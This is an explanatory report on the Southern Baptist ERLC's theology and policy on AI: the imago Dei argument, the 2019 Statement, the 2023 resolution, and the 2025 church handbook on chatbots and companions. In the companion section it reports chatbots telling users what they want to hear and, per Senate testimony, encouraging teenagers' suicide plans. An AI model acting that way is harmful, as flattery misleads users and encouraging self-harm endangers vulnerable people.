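# The Southern Baptist ERLC on AI and human dignity under Brent Leatherwood, 2022–2025

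## Who spoke for the ERLC on AI, and with what authority

The Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC) is the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention (SBC), the largest Protestant denomination in the United States. Brent Leatherwood was its president from September 2022 to July 2025. In those years the ERLC argued that human beings have worth because God made them in his image, a doctrine called the *imago Dei*. It concluded that no machine can share that worth or take over human responsibility.

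Leatherwood headed the agency, but much of the argument came from Jason Thacker, an ethicist on its staff. The SBC's "messengers", whom churches send to vote at its annual meeting, also passed a resolution on AI in June 2023. A book by an employee, a comment by a president and a vote of the messengers carry different degrees of authority, which depend on how Southern Baptists organise themselves.

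### A convention that cannot command its churches

The Southern Baptist Convention (SBC) has no hierarchy over its congregations. Its *Legal Documentation* describes a network of autonomous churches that cooperate voluntarily. Under Article IV of its constitution, the SBC "will never attempt to exercise any authority" over another Baptist body. It has nearly 47,000 churches and roughly 13 million members, according to Christian Daily's *Evan Lenow elected president of Southern Baptist Convention's Ethics and Religious Liberty*. Each cooperating church may send two messengers to the annual meeting, and up to twelve if it gives enough money.

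The messengers do have power over the institutions the churches fund jointly, including two mission boards, six seminaries and the ERLC. They elect each institution's trustees, who oversee its president. The SBC's Executive Committee handles business between annual meetings and distributes the churches' money, but under the convention's bylaws it cannot direct the institutions. Messengers cannot give orders to the institutions' staff either. In June 2024 a messenger from Texas moved to request Leatherwood's resignation, but the motion was out of order because it instructed an institution's employee, according to Baptist Press (2024), the denomination's news service.

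The ERLC's money comes mainly through the Cooperative Program, a common fund that churches give to. State conventions keep part of it, and the rest goes to national work. According to the Southern Baptist Convention's annual Book of Reports (2025), the fund took in $446.6 million in the year to September 2024, of which $187.5 million reached the national SBC. Christianity Today's *ERLC Retracts Announcement Firing President Brent Leatherwood* (2024) put the ERLC's share at just over $3 million in the previous fiscal year, about 1.6 percent of what the fund distributed.

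In return the ERLC has a defined job. The Southern Baptist Convention's organization manual gives it four assignments:

- to help churches apply the Bible's moral teaching to daily and national life;
- to speak for moral concerns in public;
- to support churches' moral witness in their own communities;
- to promote religious liberty.

The second assignment in the manual matters most here because it limits the ERLC to presenting the SBC's own moral positions when it addresses officials and the wider public. Staff can write any research they like under the first assignment, but when they speak to Congress for Southern Baptists, they need a position that Southern Baptists hold.

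Resolutions are one place to find such positions. The SBC president appoints a ten-member committee to review proposed resolutions. Messengers vote only on those the committee recommends, unless two-thirds of the messengers agree to take up another. In 2023 the committee received 23 proposals and brought nine resolutions to the floor. Its chair, South Carolina pastor David Sons, said the best resolutions "state Southern Baptist opinion and not shape" it, according to The Pathway (2023).

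By that description, the AI resolution records a consensus. It has no legal force over churches, individuals or even the SBC's own institutions. Richard Land, the ERLC's president from 1988 to 2013, made the same point in a Christian Post opinion column, *Southern Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023). He added that resolutions are still a serious indicator of where Southern Baptists agree at a given time, and that during his presidency the ERLC kept a book of past resolutions close at hand, sorted by subject.

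Leatherwood described a more formal version of this habit in June 2025, after a trustee, Jon Whitehead, asked how churches could be sure that the ERLC promoted only policies they wanted. He said staff put each possible issue through a "decision-making matrix", according to The Baptist Paper's *Southern Baptists defeat motion to abolish the ERLC* (2025). An issue must be rooted in Scripture, reflect the Baptist Faith and Message (the SBC's statement of doctrine) and respond to the will of the messengers as expressed in their resolutions.

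The ERLC itself had issued its earlier text on AI, the 2019 "Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles". After the June 2023 resolution, the agency could say that messengers had voted for the core of its view. The resolution's wording was fairly general, however, so anything more specific that the staff wrote about chatbots or the language of the AI industry rested on their own reasoning.

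### Leatherwood, Thacker and their texts

Before joining the ERLC, Leatherwood worked on Capitol Hill and was executive director of the Tennessee Republican Party. He joined the agency in 2017 as director of strategic partnerships, according to *Leatherwood Resigns ERLC Post, Miles Mullin Named Acting President* (Chandler, 2025). He rose to vice president for external affairs under Russell Moore. After Moore resigned as president in 2021, Leatherwood was chief of staff under an interim leader, Daniel Patterson, and became acting president later that year. The trustees unanimously elected him president on 13 September 2022, according to Christianity Today's *ERLC Names New President* (2022).

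Leatherwood's predecessors had drawn on theological training and pastoral experience. His own strength was policy, which may partly explain why a staff ethicist supplied so much of the theology on AI.

Thacker had begun working on AI well before Leatherwood took over. He was project leader and lead drafter of the 2019 Statement. When his book *The Age of AI* came out in 2020, he was the agency's creative director and an associate research fellow, according to an ERLC press release. Moore, who was still president, said in the release that no ethical issue kept him up at night as AI did, and complained that the church was not thinking deeply about it. Thacker sounded calmer. "I don't fear AI," he said, but he worried that Christians would come to believe that people are nothing more than machines.

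Thacker's title then changed twice. *Jason Thacker*, an author biography on the Christian website Radical, lists him as chair of research in technology ethics and director of the ERLC's research institute, and names *Following Jesus in a Digital Age* as his latest book. Point of View's *Jason Thacker, MDiv* lists the same posts and adds that he was an adjunct instructor at Boyce College in Louisville, Kentucky. By the time he wrote about AI for the National Association of Evangelicals, some time after September 2024, he was a senior fellow in bioethics and still directed the research institute. He had also become assistant professor of philosophy and ethics at Boyce and at the Southern Baptist Theological Seminary.

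*Jason Thacker*, an ERLC staff biography, lists abortion, reproductive technology, medical care and end-of-life decisions as the subjects of his fellowship. So Thacker, the ERLC's main writer on AI, kept publishing about it after his job title changed to one in another field.

The texts that bear on the ERLC's view of AI sort by author as follows:

- *The Age of AI: Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity* (2020) is Thacker's own book, from the Christian publisher Zondervan. It takes AI's effects subject by subject, including the body, sexuality, work, war, medicine, parenting and privacy.
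- *Following Jesus in a Digital Age* is also his. *The Digital Public Square: Christian Ethics in a Technological Society* carries his name as editor.
- Two shorter pieces have his byline and appeared outside the ERLC: "Why Christians Should Care about Artificial Intelligence", for Radical, and the article for the National Association of Evangelicals, which objects to the human-like terms that AI companies use for their products.
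- The 2019 Statement and "The Work of Our Hands", a 2025 handbook on AI for churches by the ERLC's research team, are institutional documents.
- The 2023 resolution, "On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies", belongs to the messengers.
- Leatherwood's words are a written comment to Baptist Press on that resolution, in June 2023.

In that comment Leatherwood thanked the resolutions committee for a "first-of-its-kind resolution for any denomination or network of churches". He noted that AI was a hot topic in Washington and abroad, and said that the Bible "gives us principles to guide us in uncharted waters". The comment welcomes the vote but makes no argument about the image of God or about what machines are. That reasoning is in the resolution and in Thacker's writing. Thacker worked for Leatherwood, but it would be a mistake to attribute Thacker's words to him.

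### The dispute over the agency

While this work went on, a growing number of Southern Baptists wanted to close the ERLC. Motions to abolish the agency were distinct from motions to defund it, but press accounts often conflate them. The Baptist Record, for instance, wrote of an attempt to "abolish or defund" the agency in 2025.

| Meeting | Motion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Defund the ERLC | Messengers voted it down |
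| June 2024 | Abolish the ERLC (Tom Ascol, Florida) | Failed, with an estimated quarter of the vote |
| June 2024 | Move all of its Cooperative Program money to the International Mission Board (Kenny Cody, Tennessee) | Went to the Executive Committee for consideration |
| June 2024 | Allow it to raise funds from outside the SBC (Ben Cole, Texas) | Messengers rejected it |
| June 2025 | Abolish the ERLC (Willy Rice, Florida) | Failed, 2,819 votes to 3,744 |

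The major floor votes in 2024 and 2025 were both on whether to abolish the ERLC. *Three major motions defeated at #SBC25* (Rash, 2025) reports that 42.84 percent of ballots in 2025 were for abolishing the agency and 56.89 percent were for keeping it, with the remaining 18 ballots disallowed. The 2024 figure is an estimate, so the size of the swing is uncertain, but opposition to the agency had clearly grown.

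Bylaw 25 requires a simple majority at two successive annual meetings to abolish the ERLC, not the two successive two-thirds votes that Baptist Press reported in 2024. Under the bylaw, Rice's side was about seven points short of winning the first vote, much closer than it would have been under a two-thirds rule.

Leatherwood briefly appeared to have lost his job between the two meetings. On Sunday 21 July 2024, President Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race, and Leatherwood called it "a selfless act". The next evening, the ERLC announced that the executive committee of its trustees had removed him. It retracted the announcement on Tuesday morning. The agency's bylaws let that committee dismiss an officer without the full board, but it had not voted. Kevin Smith, the chair of the trustees, had acted alone, believing there was a consensus. He apologised and resigned. The committee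 then said that discontent with the ERLC did not amount to grounds for dismissal, and that any suggestion of moral failing by Leatherwood was "wholly false".

Some of the critics' complaints predated Leatherwood's presidency. Moore had angered many Southern Baptists by opposing Donald Trump. Under Leatherwood, the most contentious issue was abortion, which he wanted to be illegal, though he refused to support criminal penalties for women who have one. On guns, he backed a proposal by Tennessee's governor to let authorities temporarily disarm people at risk of hurting themselves or others. His three children had survived the 2023 shooting at the Covenant School in Nashville.

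On immigration, critics objected to the ERLC's part in the Evangelical Immigration Table, a coalition they accused of receiving money from the financier George Soros. The ERLC replied that it had never taken Soros money and had no financial ties to the coalition. Kircher (2025), in *Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission survives SBC vote*, also lists critical race theory among the complaints. Ascol charged more broadly that the agency had grown "increasingly distant from the values and concerns of the churches that finance it".

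AI is not among the objections in Kircher's article, in Baptist Standard's *Leatherwood resigns as president of the ERLC* or in Christianity Today's *ERLC President Steps Down Amid Southern Baptist Discord* (2025). Some critic may have raised it elsewhere, but the dispute was not about AI. Albert Mohler, president of the seminary where Thacker teaches, had supported the AI work by endorsing *The Age of AI* in 2020, but in 2025 he spoke of "grave doubts about the utility of the ERLC".

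AI did not feature much in the agency's defence either. The achievements that trustees listed when Leatherwood left, as Chandler reported them, included 40 ultrasound machines for pregnancy centres, briefs to the Supreme Court, the defunding of Planned Parenthood and advocacy for Israel and Ukraine, but not AI. The ERLC's account of its federal policy work during 2024 lists only marijuana under the heading "Human Dignity". The messengers' approval of the AI resolution seems genuine, but there is little sign that they judged the ERLC by its work on AI.

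Leatherwood defended the commission as representing Southern Baptists. In 2024, according to ChurchLeaders' *SBC 2024* (2024), he told messengers that abolishing it would be the "wrong move" and that its work was "responsive to this Convention". In 2025 he said: "This is not my entity but yours." Land argued that, with a sympathetic president and Congress, Southern Baptists had more chance to influence policy than at any point in his lifetime. Senator James Lankford of Oklahoma, a Southern Baptist himself, sympathised with the difficulty of the job, saying that Leatherwood had to "speak for us without speaking for us".

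Leatherwood resigned on 31 July 2025, seven weeks after the vote. He gave no reason beyond saying it was "time to close this chapter of my life". Miles Mullin, his chief of staff, became acting president the same day, and Gary Hollingsworth took over as interim president in October 2025, according to the ERLC (2026). On 13 April 2026 the trustees unanimously elected Evan Lenow, an ethicist from Mississippi College who had been an ERLC research fellow since 2012, to start on 1 June.

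Lenow also inherited the dispute. The calls to abolish or defund the agency "broke his heart", according to Baptist Press' *Better Together* (2026). On 9 June, eight days after he started, messengers in Orlando elected Willy Rice president of the SBC with 57 percent of the vote. Rice had moved to abolish the ERLC a year earlier, according to Smietana's *Willy Rice, Florida pastor and abuse crisis skeptic, elected SBC president* (2026).

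## The argument from the image of God

The 2019 Statement and the 2023 Resolution are short, and both are appendices to *The Work of Our Hands*, the ERLC's 2025 handbook.

### How the two texts came about

The ERLC released the Statement in Washington on 11 April 2019. Its drafters came from business, public policy, technology, ethics and biblical theology, according to Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019). SBC messengers did not vote on it, but about 65 evangelicals endorsed it at first, including J. D. Greear, then president of the SBC. In *ERLC's AI statement voices hope, concern*, Strode (2019) put the number at nearly 70 and noted that some of the endorsers were from outside the SBC.

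The Statement has twelve articles, each consisting of a paragraph that begins "We affirm" and another that begins "We deny". Apart from the articles on work, sexuality and public policy, the signers committed themselves to these positions:

- Image of God (Article 1): God gave every person equal worth, dignity and moral agency, and people should not assign these to technology.
- Technology (Article 2): Developing AI is a proper exercise of human creativity, but the use of AI is not morally neutral.
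- Humans and AI (Article 3): AI can inform moral decisions, but people cannot hand over responsibility for them.
- Medicine (Article 4): Better diagnosis and treatment are gifts from God. Utilitarian rules for distributing care should not override the dignity of human life.
- Bias (Article 5): AI will be prone to bias because humans make it, so humans must keep checking it.
- Privacy (Article 8): Consent is necessary before anyone collects or exploits personal data, but it is not the only ethical requirement.
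- Security (Article 9): Police and intelligence services may use AI, but not to suppress free expression or other basic rights.
- War (Article 10): Humans must oversee or review any lethal action that AI carries out or substantially enables.
- The future (Article 12): AI will far surpass many human abilities but will never have the worth of a human being.

The Resolution came four years later, after the release of ChatGPT. Kristen Ferguson, vice chair of the SBC's resolutions committee, told Baptist Press (2023) that members had discussed whether it was time for a resolution on AI. The popularity of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) persuaded them that it was. Thacker was a consultant to the committee. Richard Land wrote in The Christian Post that messengers "overwhelmingly" approved the text in New Orleans that June. Leatherwood said it would become the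 cornerstone of the ERLC's advocacy on AI (McWhorter, 2023, *SBC messengers adopt ‘historic’ resolution on the ethics of AI*).

The Southern Baptist Convention's *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies* has nine "whereas" clauses giving reasons and seven "resolved" clauses stating what the messengers agreed. They asked leaders in government and industry to develop and regulate AI with "the utmost care and discernment", and users to be honest and never deceive others for unjust gain. They agreed to approach AI with hope "rather than uncritical embrace or fearful rejection".

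Much of this follows the Statement, which the messengers quoted, but they were more explicit about where human worth comes from. They said society's assumptions about humanity often rest "merely in human capacities rather than in divinely granted ontological status". Ontological status is the standing something has because of what it is, regardless of what it can do. Thacker later used the same term in his article for the National Association of Evangelicals, so the wording may have been his.

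### From conferred worth to the limits of machines

The argument has three steps:

1. God gave human beings their worth by making them in his image.
2. That worth therefore does not depend on intelligence, usefulness or any other ability.
3. So a machine that matches or exceeds human ability gains no such worth, and the people it outperforms lose none.

The argument starts from Genesis 1:26–28, where God makes humankind in his image and gives it dominion over other creatures. The messengers concluded from this that human value is "not rooted in what we do or contribute to society".

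In the third step, the claim about people follows easily, because if ability never gave them their worth, being outperformed cannot take it away. The claim about machines needs more support, because step two shows only that a machine cannot earn this worth through ability. God might still give it to one. The Statement rules that out separately, holding that humans are "distinct from all creation" and that AI will never reach "a coequal level of worth, dignity, or value". This is a claim about what God has done and will do. People who accept it do so on the authority of Scripture, and discoveries about machines have little bearing on it.

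The ERLC could therefore concede a lot about what AI can do. The messengers expected AI to "surpass human ability in particular ways", and the 2019 signers had gone further.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

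On the ERLC's view, human worth does not depend on reasoning, and Claude has none of it, however good this proof is. Someone who spent a career on the problem without success has the same worth as before, and the same worth as someone who cannot count. If human worth did depend on reasoning, the proof would be a reason to raise Claude's standing, and perhaps to lower that of the mathematicians who had failed to find one.

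The argument does not treat performance as evidence of worth, so neither this case nor any other feat by a machine could count against it. It also offers limited comfort, since a mathematician can keep full dignity and still lose a sense of purpose or a job.

### A habit older than AI

In *Defining Humanity Down*, a 2024 article for the *Journal of Christian Legal Thought*, Thacker argued that AI has exposed the mistake of defining humanity by what only humans could do, such as thinking, creating and using language. People had done this for generations. Now that machines do some of these things, people who relied on that definition are unsure what makes them special. Thacker found it ironic that "we tend to humanize our machines and dehumanize ourselves in the process".

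He had made the same case in interviews about ChatGPT in 2023. In ChurchLeaders' *ChatGPT and Christian Ethics*, he told Chamberlain that it was "far too easy" to assume people's value depends on what they do or contribute. He told Baptist Press that AI systems share or mimic some human attributes but are "not human because they are not made in the image of God", a reason that does not depend on any shortcoming in the machines.

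In the 2024 article he also called AI systems "mere objects" that do not know or understand what they are doing. He wrote that "narrow" AI, built for specific uses, was the only kind anyone had created, and that human-level AI was "likely not even possible" because people are spiritual as well as material. That description of AI is now outdated. Claude is a general-purpose system and has helped to settle one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

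Thacker's main argument does not depend on these claims, because he could grant that a machine reasons and still hold that it lacks the image of God. The Theopolis Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God*, a Christian essay, criticises believers who "desperately attempt to prove that AI doesn't really understand, reason, or create". Believers who attempt this accept that humans and machines belong on the same scale and argue only about their places on it.

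### Who answers for a machine's decision

The ERLC also claims that only humans are moral agents, meaning beings responsible for what they do. According to Article 3 of the Statement, God will judge people for their own actions and for those of the tools they create.

The ERLC presents human worth and human responsibility together, but they rest on different grounds. On the ERLC's view, an infant has full worth, yet nobody blames an infant for anything. Responsibility depends on ability, and the signers themselves wrote that technology cannot have "the capacity for moral agency", partly because they held that God judges only humans. Thacker adds a point from the Catholic philosopher Robert Spaemann, that a computer "does not know it is thinking". If a future machine did know it was thinking, the signers' claim would rest on the theological reason alone.

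Suppose a bank's software refuses a woman's loan application. Its developer trained it on old lending records, from which it learned to mark down people from her neighbourhood. The clerk who tells her cannot see why it refused her. Who is morally responsible?

The software is not, so nobody can end the matter by telling her that "the system decided". The Statement does not discuss loans, but its other articles suggest how to divide the blame:

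- The developer answers for the design. Article 5 makes bias something to expect, so failing to look for it is a fault even if nobody intended the result.
- The lender answers for choosing the software and relying on it. The same article calls for "continual human oversight and discretion", which a single check before launch would not satisfy. The lender cannot rely solely on the woman's consent to the use of her data either, because of Article 8.
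- The clerk's share depends on what the clerk could have done. A clerk who could have asked a colleague to review the case, and did not bother, is partly to blame. A clerk with no such power has little to answer for beyond passing on her complaint.

The signers never made this division themselves. In Article 10 they wrote that "human agents bear full moral responsibility" for what military systems do, but they didn't specify which agents. That leaves room for each person in a long chain to blame the next. David Brenner, an attorney and founding member of the group AI and Faith, told Christianity Today that the Statement was "strong in theology and theory but less strong on the practical issues". John Dyer had a similar reservation about Thacker's book in DTS Voice's *The Age of AI*. He noted that Thacker often introduces an issue and then urges readers to "embrace wisdom", but allowed that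 more specific guidance would have needed a lot of detail.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the developer tested carefully and nobody could have foreseen the unfair refusal, because people usually blame someone only for what that person could have known or controlled. To hold that a human is still responsible, the ERLC would probably have to blame the lender for choosing to act on refusals it could not explain. Some lenders could avoid that blame only by giving up the software.

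The ERLC's claim that tools are not neutral further complicates the argument. In 2019 the signers denied only that "the use of AI is morally neutral". By 2025 the ERLC's researchers were writing that AI itself "is not a neutral tool", because it shapes how people understand God, themselves and the world. Thacker even asks whether AI tools "are actually using us instead". He takes the idea that tools are not neutral largely from the media theorist Neil Postman, who thought every tool favours some ways of seeing the world over others.

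The same paragraph of the handbook calls humans "distinct moral agents" with a unique responsibility for the technologies they make and use. These claims are in tension. If the clerk has come to trust the software's scores after months of use, the clerk's judgement is no longer entirely independent. A tool that pushes people towards its own ends also starts to sound like an agent.

The best way to reconcile the two claims is to separate influence from agency. A casino's layout can keep gamblers at the tables, but the owner who chose the layout is responsible for it. The messengers' description of tools as "designed with distinct values and purposes in mind" fits this reading. In the loan case, some of the blame would then move from the clerk to the lender and the developer, and none to the software. The ERLC could keep both claims, but it would have to expect more of the companies that make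 and deploy AI and somewhat less of individual users, whom much of its handbook addresses.

The handbook does not always keep to this distinction. It refers to "the goals of these technologies", the sort of humanizing language Thacker objects to when AI companies use it. The phrase makes sense only as shorthand for the purposes of the people behind the tools.

### Rival readings of the image

Christians have long disagreed about what the image of God is. Thacker describes three traditional readings before giving his own:

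- As a capacity, it consists in reason, creativity or language. This view has been dominant through much of church history.
- As a relationship, it is the ability to relate to God and to other people.
- As a task, it is humanity's role as God's representative, ruling and caring for creation.

He makes much the same objection to all of them. Because of disability, age or stage of development, some people cannot reason, form relationships or carry out the task as others do. If the image consisted in any of these things, their dignity would be in doubt. For Thacker, reason, relationships and responsibility follow from the image in most people, but the image itself is a status that everyone has by being biologically human. (One sentence in the article bases dignity on "the mere presence" of human capacities. Thacker evidently left out a "not", as the rest of the article argues the opposite.)

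Defenders of the capacity reading can reply that the capacity is what the philosopher John Rawls called a "range property", which everyone within a certain range has equally. On this view a brilliant reasoner and a poor one have the same worth as long as both can reason well enough. Thacker mentions the idea but does not explain what is wrong with it. The obvious problem is that the range would still exclude some humans and might include a capable enough machine.

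The task reading is harder to dismiss, because Genesis moves straight from the image to dominion over the animals. Thacker agrees that dominion is part of the teaching, and the Statement itself warns against using technology to usurp it. Citing the theologian Ryan Peterson, Thacker replies that identity and function can depend on each other without being the same thing. This is a fair reply, but it does not prove that status comes first.

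A critic might also object that "status" names human worth without explaining it. Thacker anticipates this and quotes C. S. Lewis: "you cannot go on 'seeing through' things forever". Explanations do have to stop somewhere, but someone who bases human worth on reason or relationship could say the same. Thacker's argument about disability is better. It is strong for anyone who already believes that all humans have equal worth, but much weaker for anyone who doubts it.

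### Listeners who do not share the doctrine

Many of the people the ERLC wants to persuade do not accept Genesis as an authority. Even some Christians found the Statement narrow. Michael Paulus of Seattle Pacific University told Christianity Today that he wished it were "more diverse and inclusive, theologically as well as technologically". Thacker replied to such criticism in the ERLC's *Nine months later* that this "was by design". He wrote that the drafters did not claim to speak for all evangelicals and wanted to add their perspective to a wider conversation.

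In *Evangelicals take on artificial intelligence* (2019), the biomedical scientist Swamidass wrote that scientists "shouldn't be the only ones with a say" in AI's future. Thacker argued in a 2023 interview with Baptist Press that every law puts someone's morality into practice, so Christians have as much reason to take part as anyone else.

This is a good case for letting Christians speak, but it gives other people no reason to agree with them. That may not matter much on practical questions. According to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*, Christian and Jewish leaders signed a joint declaration calling for AI that preserves human dignity and stays under human control. People can support both aims without agreeing on what the image of God is.

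The doctrine matters more to the claim that no machine could ever have moral standing. Someone who thinks standing depends on consciousness, for example, would want to know whether a given machine is conscious before agreeing.

### A Jewish alternative

David Zvi Kalman, a research fellow at the Shalom Hartman Institute, has talked with Thacker about how a Jewish statement on AI might differ from the ERLC's. In *On AI, Jewish Thought Has Something Distinct to Say*, Kalman (2024) says the Southern Baptist reading places biological humans, including embryos, above everything else in creation. As he understands Jewish thought, biological humans have infinite value, but whether others perceive a being as human also matters, and borderline cases can have degrees of personhood. He concludes that people should "seriously consider" granting some level of personhood to machines that present themselves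 as people.

Kalman and Thacker both worry that people will think less of one another as machines catch up with them. Thacker answers that performance has no bearing on worth. Kalman fears that people who dismiss an ability as "only" something an AI can do will come to dismiss it in humans too. For example, if people call a proof mere computation when Claude finds it, they may start to think the same of a human mathematician's proof. He would therefore rather raise the status of the machine.

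Kalman admits that his approach could be used to dehumanise people with disabilities, which is Thacker's objection to the capacity reading. He therefore proposes a hybrid, in which both biology and behaviour contribute to a being's value. This answers the objection if being human is enough for full worth and behaviour matters only for machines, because disabled people then lose nothing. It does not answer the objection if a person's worth still varies with their behaviour. Kalman acknowledges that he has not fully worked out the idea.

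Kalman was more critical of the doctrine in a 2026 podcast introduction, Sinai and Synapses' *The Image of God in the Age of AI*, where he said that it "might actually be hurting more than it's helping". His examples were readings that locate the image in reason or moral choice, which become harder to defend once AI seems capable of both. Thacker's status reading avoids that problem for human worth, but the ERLC's claim about moral agency still faces it. Kalman also noted, citing a papal encyclical, that the Catholic Church took 18 centuries to resolve the tension between human dignity and slavery. Belief in the image of God may be similarly slow to settle what Christians should do about AI.

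### Later use of the argument

Baptists were still using the argument in November 2026. Messengers to the Alabama Baptist State Convention, which met on 17 and 18 November, adopted a resolution on AI and human dignity without changing the proposed text, according to The Alabama Baptist's *Pastoral support, AI concerns among 4 resolutions* (2026).

*‘No machine bears the image of God’* (Yaffee, 2026) quotes the Alabama messengers' central claim that God gave each person "dignity, worth, and moral responsibility which no machine can possess or confer". Like the 2019 signers, the messengers treated worth and responsibility as parts of a single gift. By their reasoning, a machine cannot confer worth, so the woman who was refused a loan would have had no more of it if the software had approved her.

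## Chatbots, companionship and work

A pastor who accepts the argument from the image of God may still not know whether to let a chatbot draft a sermon. The ERLC addressed such questions in *The Work of Our Hands*, its handbook for churches. Foley (2025) reports in *ERLC warns against use of artificial intelligence to write sermons* that the ERLC released it on 25 September 2025. Leatherwood had resigned eight weeks earlier.

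RaShan Frost, the agency's director of research, wrote the foreword and told CBN News that churches needed "practical scenarios" as well as theology. The cover credits only the research team, but Thacker probably contributed, because his complaint about humanising machines reappears almost word for word.

The team starts from six principles:

1. God is the source of truth and goodness, so Christians should look to him first.
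2. God made people in his image, and their worth does not depend on performance.
3. God calls people to care for creation, for his glory and their neighbours' good.
4. God designed people for community with him and with one another.
5. AI is not neutral, because it shapes how people see God, themselves and the world.
6. Spiritual growth changes the whole person and takes more than information.

Twelve scenarios follow, each with a question for a pastor. In one, members of a youth group use ChatGPT to write their school essays, and in another, a church member posts AI-generated falsehoods about a public official. The answers are rarely a simple yes or no, and most are based on the principles about community and spiritual growth.

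### A companion that says "I"

The ERLC holds that a person with no friends has as much worth as anyone else. It objects to AI companions, meaning chatbots that people use as friends, partners or confidants, because it believes people need relationships with other people. Its researchers cite Genesis 2:18, where God says it is not good for man to be alone. In their view, a chatbot that calls itself "I" presents itself as a person but only imitates a relationship, and it should never replace "a rich embodied community".

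Thacker had touched on AI companions in 2024. His example of a humanised machine was Friend, a pendant that constantly listens to its wearer and sends messages to their phone. In his article for the National Association of Evangelicals (NAE), he also objected to smaller habits, such as calling Siri "she", and to OpenAI's labelling a feature "reason" and marking it with a light bulb.

This argument depends less on the word "embodied" than it seems to. Two friends on the phone are not physically together either, but their friendship is still real. The difference is that a chatbot's user has no friend at the other end. That makes the objection more open to challenge than the ERLC's claim about worth, because the ERLC would find it harder to call a chatbot's friendship an imitation if a future chatbot had experiences of its own.

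Many users know that they are talking to a machine and like it anyway. The researchers offer these users a more practical argument. They concede that "relationships" with chatbots are easier than human ones, which are "often messy, time consuming, inefficient, and difficult", but they worry that people will give up on human relationships.

Moore, Leatherwood's predecessor, was more alarmed. In *Chatbot Companionship Will Make Our Loneliness Crisis Worse* (2025), he compared companions to the idols in Isaiah 44, where a carpenter burns part of a log for warmth and worships the rest. He wrote that companions tell people what they want to hear, so what we hear is "only an echo of ourselves". He argued that real intimacy needs the friction of a friend who can disagree with us or hurt us. Moore expected nothing from Congress, whose members he thought were too old to understand social media, let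 alone regulate it. The handbook, by contrast, called on policymakers to wake up.

In Christianity Today's *ChatGPT announces new erotica feature* (2025), one speaker described users who had trusted a chatbot to tell them what to do and then felt it was echoing what they expected. But this complaint is about how companies build chatbots now. If a developer made one that argued back, Moore would have to rely on the comparison with idols, which amounts to the claim that nobody is there.

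The ERLC took a position on sexual uses of AI in 2019, well before ChatGPT existed. In Article 6 of that year's Statement, the signers reserved sex for marriage between a man and a woman. They denied that sexual pleasure justifies developing or using AI, and said AI should not "intrude upon or substitute for" sex between husband and wife. These objections apply to erotic chatbots whether or not the chatbots harm anyone.

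The signers also condemned the "objectification of humans" that results from sexual uses of AI. A private exchange with a chatbot involves only one human, so it could harm only the user or people the user meets later. Someone who does not share the ERLC's view of marriage would want evidence of that harm.

### Who uses companions, and what happens to them

Most American teenagers have tried an AI companion, 72 percent of them according to RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025). The Gibbons Institute's *AI Companions* cites a 2025 Common Sense Media survey, probably the source of RAND's figure, in which more than 70 percent had experimented with a companion and over half did so monthly. It also cites a Wheatley Institute finding that about one in five young adults experimented with simulated companionship, and a University of Michigan study in which about 12 percent of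 adults over fifty sought social connection from AI.

The ERLC's researchers were therefore right that the issue is not limited to young people. But the figures measure use, and the 72 percent counts any teenager who tried an AI companion even once out of curiosity.

The evidence on loneliness is weaker and mixed. According to the Gibbons Institute, many people who are socially anxious, neurodivergent or new to a place report feeling less lonely in the short term. These reports are some evidence of a benefit, but they don't show whether people would have felt better anyway or how they felt a year later.

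Psychologists warn that long chatbot conversations may affect children's social development and mental health, according to OPB's *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots* (2025). Parents told a Senate hearing that two teenagers had died by suicide after prolonged exchanges with chatbots that encouraged their plans. The testimony does not establish how common such cases are.

In July 2026 the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry told parents that AI companions "are not safe tools for children". Its *AI Chatbots* (2026) adds that teenagers with anxiety or depression may be especially vulnerable. Anxious people are also among those who report relief, so the users who benefit most from a companion may also be the most at risk. This evidence justifies caution with children, but it is not enough to support Moore's flat prediction that companions will make loneliness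 worse.

One of the handbook's scenarios is about a teenager who has withdrawn from other people and grown attached to a chatbot. His parents have found discussions of sexuality and self-harm in the chat history. The researchers recommend honest conversation, shared access to his devices, parental controls and long-term support from adults he knows. They add that a ban alone will not work, because it does nothing about his loneliness. All of that is sensible, but they suggest professional help only "as needed". Because the chats discuss self-harm, his parents should call a professional straight away.

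The Baptist Courier's *What the Church Needs to Know About Teens Turning to AI Companions* (2025) similarly recommends mentoring, youth gatherings and help for parents. Todd Jones, a youth pastor, told the paper that "nothing should outdo the church when it comes to relationships".

### The woman on the waiting list

Another scenario concerns a church member who wants biblical counselling but faces a long wait. She has found a service that uses a chatbot for talk therapy, and asks her pastor whether it would be all right to use it. The ERLC's researchers "highly discourage" it, for three reasons:

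- She needs people from her church beside her. A chatbot provides information, which is only part of counselling.
- Sending her to a machine may imply that the church cannot care for her, or that her troubles do not matter enough.
- AI is not competent to interpret and apply Scripture, which biblical counselling requires.

They want the pastor to step in himself, consult the leaders of the women's ministry and find outside help if she needs it.

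A woman who is ashamed of something, in a church where everyone knows her, has good reason to try a chatbot first. It is available immediately, and she may be more honest with it. In an earlier column for Christianity Today, Moore relayed an AI expert's remark that people will tell an AI things they would never admit to a human being. His example was that a patient may understate their drinking to a doctor but give a chatbot a figure closer to the truth.

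The researchers say that when a woman is on a waiting list for a counsellor, her church should not leave her to wait alone. That works if the church has someone able to help. In a small congregation with an untrained pastor, she may have to choose between the chatbot and nothing for the next month, and the researchers do not say which is worse. They also assume that the chatbot would replace a counsellor, but she might use it only until her appointment.

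The ERLC says less about shame. It could argue that a woman who is ashamed of something needs a person who knows the worst about her and stays, which a chatbot cannot offer. That may well be true, but she still has to say it aloud for the first time, and practising with a chatbot could make it easier to tell her pastor.

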